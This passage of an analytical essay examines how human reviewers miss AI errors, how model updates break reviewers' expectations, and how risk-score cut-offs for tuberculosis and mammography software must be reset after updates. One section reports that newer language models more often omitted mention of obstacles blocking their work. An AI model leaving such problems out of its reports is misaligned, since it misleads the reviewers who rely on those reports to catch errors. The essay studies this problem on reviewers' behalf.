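Feedback after every case can still fail to correct a reviewer. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and saw at once whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict the drug's effect. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had.

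The physicians gave the drug to 89% of patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". Afterwards they rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, though the right answer was 50 for both. Their own choices had skewed the evidence. They treated more of the "high" group, so about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with 48% of the "low" group. The label would therefore have looked accurate to anyone who did not separate treated from untreated patients.

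That excuse does not apply to the second experiment, in which the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, though the correct rating was zero. The rating for the "high" group is close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients, as one would expect if the physicians paid little attention to patients who recovered without the drug.

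Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them whether the system was experimental, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications. Even so, the physicians were rating what they had just seen. In Li and Steyvers' dots experiment, participants learned after each case whether the AI was right, whereas the physicians learned whether a patient had recovered and had to compare recovery rates across four groups to find out anything about the AI.

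Many outcomes at work are like the physicians', and they also tend to come late and reveal only some of the errors. If an insurer underpays a customer's food-spoilage claim, the customer will probably complain, but one who receives AUD 450 for a loss of AUD 250 probably won't. The handler who approved both payments would hear only about the underpayment and conclude that overpayments had stopped.

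People often don't change their stated opinion of an AI even when they are told after every case whether it was right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed data from 240 people who each made 30 decisions with AI help in grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, they did not change their estimate. They were more likely to change it when the outcome was further from what they expected. Those who never changed their estimates had seen results just as surprising as everyone else's, and their final estimates were further from the AI's true accuracy than other people's.

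People's reliance on an AI can also differ from what they believe about it. Biswas and colleagues distinguish three failures: people don't change their estimate of the AI, they change it too little, or they change it but go on relying on the AI as before. Jones and colleagues saw something like the third. Students without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one, yet followed its advice just as often. A survey asking reviewers whether they trust the new model could therefore give a misleading picture of how they use it. However, the analysis by Biswas and colleagues is descriptive and doesn't model how beliefs affect reliance. An estimate may also stay the same because people round it, or because keeping it is sensible.

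How sensible depends on how much experience the person is drawing on. The benchmark that Biswas and colleagues use for a rational estimate is:

expected accuracy = (S × p + right) / (S + right + wrong)

Here *p* is the accuracy the person expected at the start, and *S* is the number of cases that expectation is weighted as. The other two terms are the AI's right and wrong answers since then. Suppose a claims handler expects 90% accuracy, and a new model gets 12 of its first 20 claims right. She should now expect 70% if her expectation has the weight of ten cases, but 89% if it has the weight of 500. An experienced handler may therefore hardly react to a bad run, which would be right if the model had not changed. She needs to know that it has changed before she can set her earlier experience aside.

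An announcement alone may not be enough, however. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust after an update that made performance worse. It also cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that simply telling people a model has been updated can help restore trust after failures. That is useful when the new model is better, but the same notice might make reviewers less careful when it is worse.

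Another approach is to give reviewers a substitute for the true answer while they are deciding. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from June 2026, tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had deliberately put clinically significant errors in three of these. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average judgement of three AI models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

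This is the most encouraging result for human review, especially as training alone had not protected physicians in an earlier trial. In that trial, according to Sánchez, all 44 physicians had 20 hours of instruction in AI, but those who received erroneous suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. But the later trial gave both cues to the same group, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light's reliability also depends on the three models behind it, and models can probably spot errors that researchers plant more easily than errors that models tend to share. Because the trial compared physicians with and without cues rather than before and after a decline, it tested whether they could catch errors but not whether they could tell that a system had got worse.

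### Does long use of AI wear down the skill that reviewers need?

All the remedies that rely on the reviewer's own judgement assume that she has kept her skill. If the physician in the earlier example got 65% of heart sounds right instead of 75%, her rate of disagreement with the AI would rise by nine percentage points instead of 15 when the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%. If she were down to 50%, no better than guessing, the rate would not rise at all, however inaccurate the AI became.

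Laboratory studies can provide little evidence on whether this happens. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session. Measures of trust or reliance also may not reveal a loss of skill. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor withdraws the camera.

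Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop. As a possible mechanism, Zhou cites another study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on.

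But the Polish study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed. For example, women made up 62% of the first group and 55% of the second. The researchers adjusted for these differences, though Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell too, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Sánchez, whose search found no other direct evidence, classes the result as a signal from a single study.

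A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, it stayed between 26.7% and 28.3% throughout. From the first phase to the last, the share fell for six doctors, rose for five and stayed about the same for two, which looks like ordinary variation.

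The Norwegian figures are compatible with a modest loss. When the experienced doctors no longer had the software, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times those at the start (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding adjusted figure in Poland was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the two ranges overlap. Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors estimated polyp size by eye. In a third study, Okumura and colleagues found that unassisted detection held steady over three years. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors also improve with practice over such a long period, which could hide a loss.

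Pedersen and colleagues suggest how to reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people go back to working unaided. If so, doctors could regain their skills while a hospital withdraws a faulty system for several months, but a claims handler who relied on the old model until the day of an update would have had little time to regain hers by the next morning.

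## Can a more accurate model make the reviewed work worse?

Reviewers who don't notice when a model gets worse may also fail to adjust when it gets better. Even if the new model makes fewer mistakes, more of them can get past review if they occur in the kinds of cases reviewers have learned to let through.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who decides which patients should join a costly support programme when they leave hospital. An AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted. After a year, the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer deploys a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. Among 1,000 patients, the errors fall from 50 to 20, but if all 20 involve elderly patients, they are in the only group whose predictions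 she no longer questions.

### The compatibility score

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues carry the idea over to people. An update is compatible with one user's mental model if the new model is right in every case where she trusted the old one and it was right. It is compatible for all users if it is right in every case the old model got right. Few updates will meet that standard, so the researchers measure how close an update comes:

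compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

Suppose an insurer runs 1,000 past claims through its old model and a new one.

| | Old model right | Old model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model right | 860 | 80 | 940 |
| New model wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The new model's accuracy is 94%, up from 90%, and its compatibility with the old one is 860/900, or 0.956. This score can't vary much between two accurate models. The new model makes only 60 errors, so the score would be 0.933 even if all of them fell on claims the old model got right, and about 0.94 if its errors were unrelated to the old model's. The insurer learns more from the 40 errors the new model makes on claims the old one got right, which are two-thirds of all its errors.

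Suppose also that the claims handler has learned exactly where the old model fails, so she catches 80% of the errors there and 30% of those elsewhere. With the old model, 20 errors in 1,000 claims get past her. With the new one, she misses four of the 20 familiar errors and 28 of the 40 new ones, for a total of 32. With a fully compatible model that also made 60 errors, she would miss 12.

### An update at round 75

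To test the argument on people, Bansal and colleagues built a game and hired workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each of 150 rounds, a worker saw an object such as a blue square and decided whether it was defective. An AI assistant named Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right recommendation earned four cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16.

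The game assigned the true answers at random, so nobody could become good at spotting defects. Workers could only learn when to trust Marvin, which was wrong about objects with certain visible features, such as all blue squares. They saw what they had earned after every round.

Marvin, the AI, was right 80% of the time until round 75, when an update raised its accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, its errors kept the same pattern. For a second group, the update was compatible, meaning it only removed errors, so Marvin might now fail on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For a third group, the update was incompatible, and Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. The compatible update raised workers' earnings. The incompatible update lowered them below what workers earned with no update, because workers had to learn again where Marvin failed.

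The payoffs explain much of this result. A worker who knows exactly where Marvin fails earns an average of 3.2 cents a round when he is 80% accurate and 3.4 cents when he is 85% accurate, a gain of only 0.2 cents. If all his errors after the update fall on objects she used to trust him with, and she keeps her old habits, she earns 0.2 cents a round, three cents less than before. She then needs 15 rounds of well-informed play to make up for each round of outdated habits. With 75 rounds left, she would earn more than without the update only if she relearned the whole pattern within four rounds, but on average she would meet a new error only about once in seven rounds. This is the worst case, and the update in the game may have been milder. The researchers chose the payoffs to mimic work in which a mistake costs far more than a right decision earns. With a smaller penalty, an incompatible update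 would do less damage.

Marvin was a simple simulation that failed according to a rule with two or three conditions, while a real model's failures seldom follow a rule that anyone could state. Real reviewers therefore probably have a vaguer mental model of when the AI fails, so a change to the AI would invalidate less of what they know. Unlike Marvin's users, they also seldom find out after each case whether they were right, so relearning would take them longer.

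### Training a model to avoid new errors

Compatibility would matter little if updates were usually compatible. Bansal and colleagues tested whether they are, using a simulation with no human participants. They trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, then compared the two on three tasks: predicting whether an offender would commit another crime, whether a borrower would default and whether a hospital patient would die. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and a small neural network. In the table, performance is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who dies, above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

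| Method | Task | Performance, old | Performance, new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Default | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Death | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Default | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Death | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

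Every update improved performance but also introduced many new errors. These were weak models, however. A compatibility of 0.40 means that the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one got right, so at least one of them was right no more than 62.5% of the time. Two models that are each right 90% of the time could not score nearly that low.

Bansal and colleagues propose to fix the problem in training. A model normally learns by minimising a loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. They add a second penalty, which they call dissonance:

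new loss = loss + λ × dissonance

Dissonance equals the loss on cases the old model got right and zero on all others. The developer chooses λ, the weight of this extra penalty. If λ is 2, an error on a case the old model got right adds three times as much to the total loss as the same error on a case it got wrong, so training tends to avoid new errors first.

Raising λ makes the new model more compatible and, past some point, less accurate. In the simulations, accuracy fell little over the first half of the gain in compatibility and more over the rest. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities. That worked worse on all three tasks, because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

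When compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, Microsoft, in *Creating better AI partners*, recommends explaining to users how the model has changed. Bansal and colleagues doubt this will always be practical. Developers may update a model often, an update can arbitrarily change where the model fails, and it may be impossible to summarise those changes in a way people can understand.

A single λ also treats all users alike, though each sees different cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises a system's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers it to 60% on faces, so the system becomes less useful to her. The paper's method gives extra weight in training to the kinds of case a user has dealt with before. On average it improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility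 by around 20%, and for some users by up to 300%. Of the ten students listed for one set of school exercises, three had slightly worse results than with the ordinary method, and the one whose result improved by about 300% had work that differed strongly from everyone else's. These were again tests on stored data, so they can't show whether any user would have made better decisions.

Only the company that trains a model can use either method. An insurer that buys its model from a provider can't change the training loss, but it can compute the compatibility score on its own past claims if it still has access to the old model or kept that model's answers.

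### Later tests with people

In *What Lies Beneath*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested two commercial face-recognition models from Microsoft, one from 2017 and one from 2021. They used the set-up of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website where people identify soldiers in old photographs. The software lists similar faces, and the user decides whether any of them is the same person, much as a police operator does. On the photographs in the experiment, the new model returned 76% of the correct matches, against 54% for the old one, and ranked them higher. Each of 252 online participants did eight searches. The researchers picked one of the two models at random for each search and didn't tell participants which.

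Participants found 62.6% of the correct matches in the new model's lists and 56.1% of those in the old model's. When they declared a match, they were right about 81% of the time with either model. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, which seems too harsh because their percentages cover only matches that were in the lists, and the new model listed more of them. Multiplying the share of correct matches each model listed by the share of those that participants found suggests that people and software together found roughly 30% of all correct matches with the old model and 48% with the new one. The much better model did improve the reviewed work, mainly because the software found more matches.

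The experiment provides less evidence about misplaced trust. The model could change from one search to the next, so participants had no chance to form habits around the old one. They also couldn't tell when it had changed. When asked after each search whether the model was the same as in the previous search, they were right 49% of the time. They said it was different in 57% of the cases where it had changed and 62% of those where it hadn't. The comparison screen showed the number of faces in each list, which averaged 378 for the old model and 20 for the new one, but participants judged whether the model had changed mostly by how accurate the results seemed.

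In a follow-up, ten regular users of the website knew that a new model was available and could switch between the two for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. One user found a face that the old model ranked second and the new model didn't list at all, which is a loss of compatibility in real use. The users also had different theories about the models. Some thought the old model was slower, though both took the same time, and one guessed the new model could read writing on the photographs. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls their situation "update opacity", meaning that users can't understand how or why an update has changed the system.

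An explanation from the AI might show a reviewer that the model now works differently. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested how people react when the explanations change. Participants judged whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous, with an AI that gave a prediction and highlighted the two features that most influenced its prediction. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. Some participants then saw the same features highlighted as the old model would have highlighted, while others saw one or two different ones. The predictions were identical in all groups. A similar experiment used loan defaults, a subject about which people have more ideas of their own.

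Participants noticed that the explanations had changed, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the change affected how often participants followed the AI. In the loan experiment, participants' stated trust and satisfaction rose when the new explanations fitted what they already believed and fell when they didn't. Reviewers could therefore trust a model more because its explanations are more plausible, even if it is no more accurate. The experiments can't show whether people would have spotted a worse model from its explanations, because the predictions stayed the same.

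People are poor at recognising harmful updates, even when they know updates can do harm. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, 280 participants corrected a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, a new version replaced the agent, and most participants could accept or reject it after watching the old and new versions side by side. The researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse. Among participants who watched both versions on the grid they had just corrected, only 42% of judgements about harmful updates were right, which is worse than chance. When the researchers instead chose the grid on which the two versions' scores differed most, 72.7% were right.

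Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so asking reviewers whether a demonstration helped them would not have revealed the difference. Participants who saw the familiar grid were better at judging whether an update had helped on that grid, so carelessness alone does not explain the result. But they learned little about the other grids from it. An insurer that shows its handlers the new model on a few familiar claims could falsely reassure them in the same way. Showing them claims on which the two models disagree would be more useful. However, the test involved simple agents and online volunteers. Picking the most informative grid also required a known scoring rule, whereas an insurer would first have to establish the right answer to each disputed claim.

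### How large must the gain in accuracy be?

A manager could reply that a large enough gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of compatibility. This is true, and the insurer's example shows how large the gain has to be. The update reduces the number of errors that get past the handler if:

new errors × (*b* − *a*) < *a* × fall in total errors

Here *a* is the share of errors she misses where she expects them, and *b* is the share she misses elsewhere. In the example, *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.7 and total errors fall by 40, so the update helps only if the new model makes fewer than 16 errors where she doesn't expect them. It makes 40, so the reviewed work gets worse.

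The insurer could also ignore compatibility if the new model were good enough. The old model made 100 errors in 1,000 claims. If the new one made 28 or fewer, the handler would let fewer errors through than before, even if all the new model's errors were new.

The threshold depends on how well the handler's habits fit the old model. If she missed only 2% of the errors where she expected them, two of the old model's errors got past her, and a new model with only new errors would have to make two or fewer to be sure of doing better. If she missed half of all errors wherever they occurred, any reduction in the total would help. The manager's reply is therefore strongest where knowing the model helps reviewers least.

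The calculation treats *a* and *b* as fixed, but both can change. As handlers learn where the new model fails, *b* falls and a harmful update can become a useful one, but only if they have time before the next release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with two other models in between, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. At that pace, a handler who needs three months to learn a model's weaknesses would never finish before the next release. Conversely, handlers may miss a larger share of errors of every kind when errors become rare. An average over all claims can also hide a group for whom the service gets worse, as with the doctor's elderly patients.

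### What a language model leaves out

The compatibility score suits language models less well than it suits Marvin, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the old model always gets 900 of 1,000 claims right and gets each of the other 100 right half of the time. It would get about 950 claims right in one run, and about 925 of those right again in a second run, so its compatibility with itself is only 0.974. An insurer should measure the old model's compatibility with itself before blaming an update for new errors.

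A language model also reports what it did, and reviewers use that report to decide where to look. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests, covers this under "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's overall finding that the new models were similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

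Such an omission takes away the reviewer's reason to look more closely, as when the claims model stopped passing illegible receipts to the handlers. Suppose a model can't open the photograph of Laura's spoiled food and proposes a payout based on the receipt alone. If the old model flagged the unopened photograph and the new one proposes the same sum without flagging it, the compatibility score would not reflect the difference. The insurer would also have to count how often each model's reports flag a known problem.

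The handler is unlikely to make up for this by reading more carefully, since even the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages missed most omissions. Because improper actions fell while omissions rose, the number of errors that get past review could rise or fall.

OpenAI says instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A business that builds its own product on the same model would need to write and test similar instructions itself.

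The evidence on whether people generally find newer models' mistakes harder to spot is indirect. In the face-search experiment, the new model returned closer lookalikes, so its wrong suggestions might have been more convincing. When a list contained no correct match, participants wrongly accepted a face 27.5% of the time with the new model and 25.4% with the old one, a difference that chance could explain. Their odds of declaring a match were 46% higher with the new model, but its lists contained more true matches. Spotting a wrong face is also a different task from finding a false statement in fluent text. A direct test would give the same reviewers work by an older and a newer language model, with known errors in both, and compare how many they caught in each.

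The first reports on GPT-6.2 suggest that a single release can reduce some errors and increase others. Keverenge writes that although the models had impressive benchmark results, early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks that the models ended too soon. A reviewer will notice a loop or a confusing answer, but she may accept a half-finished task if the model's report doesn't mention what is missing. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements to the models. If so, part of what they learned about the models' weaknesses was out of date by launch day.

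## Does a risk score mean the same thing after an update?

Organisations usually choose a triage threshold, the cut-off that decides which cases people review, by looking at the current version's scores. If the next version scores the same cases higher or lower, people will review a different set of cases even though the cut-off is the same.

This effect can be large in software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. CAD4TB, from Delft Imaging, scores each X-ray from 0 to 100, and health workers take a sputum sample from people who score above a cut-off. In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) ran three successive versions on the X-rays of 9,912 people in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. The last column of the table gives the cut-off at which each version came closest to a radiologist's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease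 who are flagged.

| Version | Median score | People above a cut-off of 40 | Confirmed cases missed at 40 | Cut-off matching the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 27.0% | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 35 | 45.9% | 11 | 47 |
| 7 | 11 | 10.3% | 33 | 20 |

A clinic that moved from version 5 to version 7 and kept its cut-off of 40 would have tested fewer than half as many people and missed 33 cases instead of 20. Its laboratory would have had less work, so staff might have mistaken the update for an improvement.

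The three versions were about equally good by the usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which was 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80. The AUC is the chance that the software scores a person with the disease above one without it. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether an old cut-off still suits the new scores. If a developer halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but a cut-off of 40 would pick out only people who used to score above 80.

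### Two versions on 117,709 mammograms

A better model can also move individual cases across a cut-off in both directions. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 (lowest risk of cancer) to 10. They used 117,709 screening examinations from two Norwegian centres, taken from 2009 to 2018. Two radiologists had read each examination at the time. Screening had found 737 cancers, and another 200, called interval cancers, were found between screenings.

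The AUC for cancers found at screening rose from 0.949 with the old version to 0.976 with the new one, so the chance that a woman with such a cancer ranks below a woman without one fell from about 5% to about 2.4%. With interval cancers included, the AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928.

| Examinations with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 | Moved up to 10 | Dropped below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
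| All 117,709 | 11,936 | 12,605 | | |
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) | 58 | 11 |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) | 23 | 24 |
| 3,071 false positives | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) | | |

(The paper prints 11,963 for the first figure, but only 11,936 fits its other totals.) The false positives are women the radiologists called back for more tests who turned out not to have cancer.

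The old version gave top scores to 90 of the 200 interval cancers and the new version to 89, but 47 cancers moved into or out of the top-score group. The new version kept 98% of the old version's top scores for cancers found at screening but only 73% of those for interval cancers, as measured by the compatibility score.

The cancers that moved into or out of the top score also differed in size and grade. Among invasive cancers found at screening, those that rose to 10 had a median diameter of 9 mm, compared with 13 mm for those that both versions scored 10. Six of the ten invasive cancers that dropped out of the top score were grade 3, the most aggressive grade, compared with nine of the 45 that moved up and had a known grade. Ten cancers are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to check which cancers a new version ranks lower, not just how many.

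### What the update does to two reading rules

The effect of these changes depends on the rule for assigning readers. One rule assigns a second reader only to examinations that score 10. Larsen and colleagues report that the Swedish MASAI trial, which used this rule with version 1.7, found 29% more cancers at screening than standard double reading. Another rule would assign no human reader to examinations that score 1. The table applies each rule to the Norwegian examinations and, for the second, assumes two readers for every examination that scores above 1.

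| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A second reader only for score 10** | | |
| Readings by radiologists | 129,645 | 130,314 |
| Cancers found at screening that get a second reader | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers that get a second reader | 90 | 89 |
| **No human reader for score 1** | | |
| Readings by radiologists | 206,724 | 214,292 |
| Cancers found at screening that nobody would read | 5 | 0 |
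| Interval cancers that nobody would read | 9 | 2 |

If only score 10 gets a second reader, the update adds 669 readings, or 0.5%. In total, 81 cancers gain a second reader and 35 lose one, but a second reader makes a difference only if the first would have missed the cancer. Of the cancers found at screening, 58 moved into score 10 and 11 moved out. The two original radiologists had disagreed on 23 of the 58, with one judging the images normal, so a single reader equally likely to be either of them would have missed 11 or 12. Both had rated three of the 11 suspicious, so they disagreed on at most eight, and a single reader would miss at most four. The net gain is therefore perhaps seven to 12 cancers rather than 47 (58 minus 11).

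For 20 of the 24 interval cancers whose scores dropped below 10, both original radiologists had seen nothing suspicious. Removing the second reader would probably change little for those 20, although a top score might have made someone look more closely.

If no human reads examinations scored 1, radiologists have to read 3,784 more examinations after the update, because the new version gives fewer of them a 1. However, all five cancers that would have gone unread with the old version now reach a radiologist. The programme could do better by also leaving examinations scored 2 unread. In the new version, scores 1 and 2 together cover 21,247 examinations and include only one cancer found at screening, so this rule would save more work than the old version did with score 1 alone and miss fewer cancers.

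The study measures only the scores, because no radiologist read these images with help from either version. In the new version, 189 more of the former false positives score 10, but the study can't show whether radiologists would call back more women as a result or learn to dismiss those scores. Automation bias might also make radiologists less careful when a score is low. All the images came from one manufacturer's machines.

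### Five tests of one system in Moscow

Larsen and colleagues changed the version but kept the scoring categories fixed. A Moscow health-department centre instead chose a new cut-off each time it tested Celsus Mammography, a program that scores each breast from 0 to 1. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) reports five tests on a set of 100 mammograms, half of them with suspicious findings.

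| Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The first version failed the test, which required an AUC of at least 0.81, and the developer changed the model before trying again. Later versions were much better, but the last one missed more findings than the one before it, though it also raised fewer false alarms. This was possible because the testers used the Youden index, which picks the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, so a percentage point of either counts the same. If 1% of 10,000 women had cancer, version 0.18 would miss seven more cancers than version 0.17 and raise about 1,500 fewer false alarms. A screening programme might accept or refuse that exchange, but the index doesn't take the programme's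 preference into account.

With only about 50 positive cases, the fall in sensitivity from 0.92 to 0.85 could be due to chance. The testers also measured accuracy on the same mammograms they had used to choose the cut-off, which tends to make every version look more accurate than it is.

An expert radiologist graded a sample of the program's results each month. The grades dipped in months 15 and 16, which Vasilev and colleagues attribute to a change of expert in month 15. But version 0.17 was also installed that month, so the dip could have come from the update. An organisation that wants to measure an update's effect should avoid changing its assessors at the same time.

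### How to reset a cut-off

To reset a cut-off, an organisation runs the new version on a sample of its own cases, ideally before the switch, and looks for the score that keeps its chosen measure, such as workload or sensitivity, the same.

A project can choose a cut-off that keeps its workload steady without knowing which people have TB. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how a screening project in Manila did this when it first introduced CAD4TB. Radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for a laboratory test, and the laboratory could handle about that share. The team scored the 641 X-rays and found that the 224th-highest score was 27.03. It started with a cautious cut-off of 25, raised it to 28 when referrals reached 37.5% within two weeks, and raised it to 32 eight months later.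 By the team's own count, the last change saved 402 tests and missed seven of 340 confirmed cases. The manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 60 would have missed 88. After an update, the project could rescore the same X-rays and use the new 224th-highest score to set its cut-off.

This method controls how many cases people review but not how many risky cases they miss. If the new version ranks cases less accurately, reviewers with the same workload will miss more of the risky ones.

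Keeping sensitivity the same after an update requires cases with known answers. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) used laboratory results for 2,708 people in Viet Nam, 280 of whom tested positive for tuberculosis. With a cut-off of 0.217, the old version flagged 253 of the 280. The new version tended to give higher scores, so the same cut-off flagged 270, which was 17 more, but raised the number of laboratory tests by 570, from 1,568 to 2,138. Ranking the positive cases by their new scores and setting the cut-off so that 253 were above it gave a new cut-off of 0.480. The new version then needed 1,633 tests, slightly more than the old one, a difference that chance could explain. Its AUC had risen from 0.76 to 0.78, but the improvement was mostly at sensitivities between 25% and 75%, which are too low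 for a screening programme.

How far the cut-off score must move after an update can depend on whether sensitivity or specificity is held constant. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, tested two versions of another program, qXR, on 12,890 X-rays from Bangladesh. The cut-off had to move only from 61 to 60 to keep sensitivity at 90%, but from 67 to 51 to keep specificity at 70%.

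When a disease is rare, finding enough confirmed cases to estimate sensitivity takes a lot of screening. According to the Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes 138 confirmed cases. If 500 people in 100,000 have tuberculosis, that means screening 27,600 people. Most organisations also have incomplete records because they rarely check the cases below the cut-off. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2025) lists the scarcity of test results for people with low scores as an obstacle to estimating accuracy. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, recommend either testing everyone in the sample or testing a random selection of those with low scores and weighting the results accordingly.

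The sample used to set a cut-off has to be local and recent. For CAD4TB version 7, the cut-off that matched radiologists' sensitivity was 20 in South Africa and 58 in Bangladesh, where the radiologists were more sensitive and everyone in the study had symptoms. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set the cut-off for Google's mammography system using British images from around 2016. When they ran the system in the background at two screening services in 2023, its AUC was still 0.98, but it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Resetting the cut-off with about two weeks of new data lowered the system's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. The cut-off had become unsuitable because the images changed, even though the software stayed the same.

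New equipment may be one reason. In the same study's older images, the system recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those screened on an older one. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that test data cover the machines and image-processing settings in use, and women of different ages, ethnicities and breast densities.

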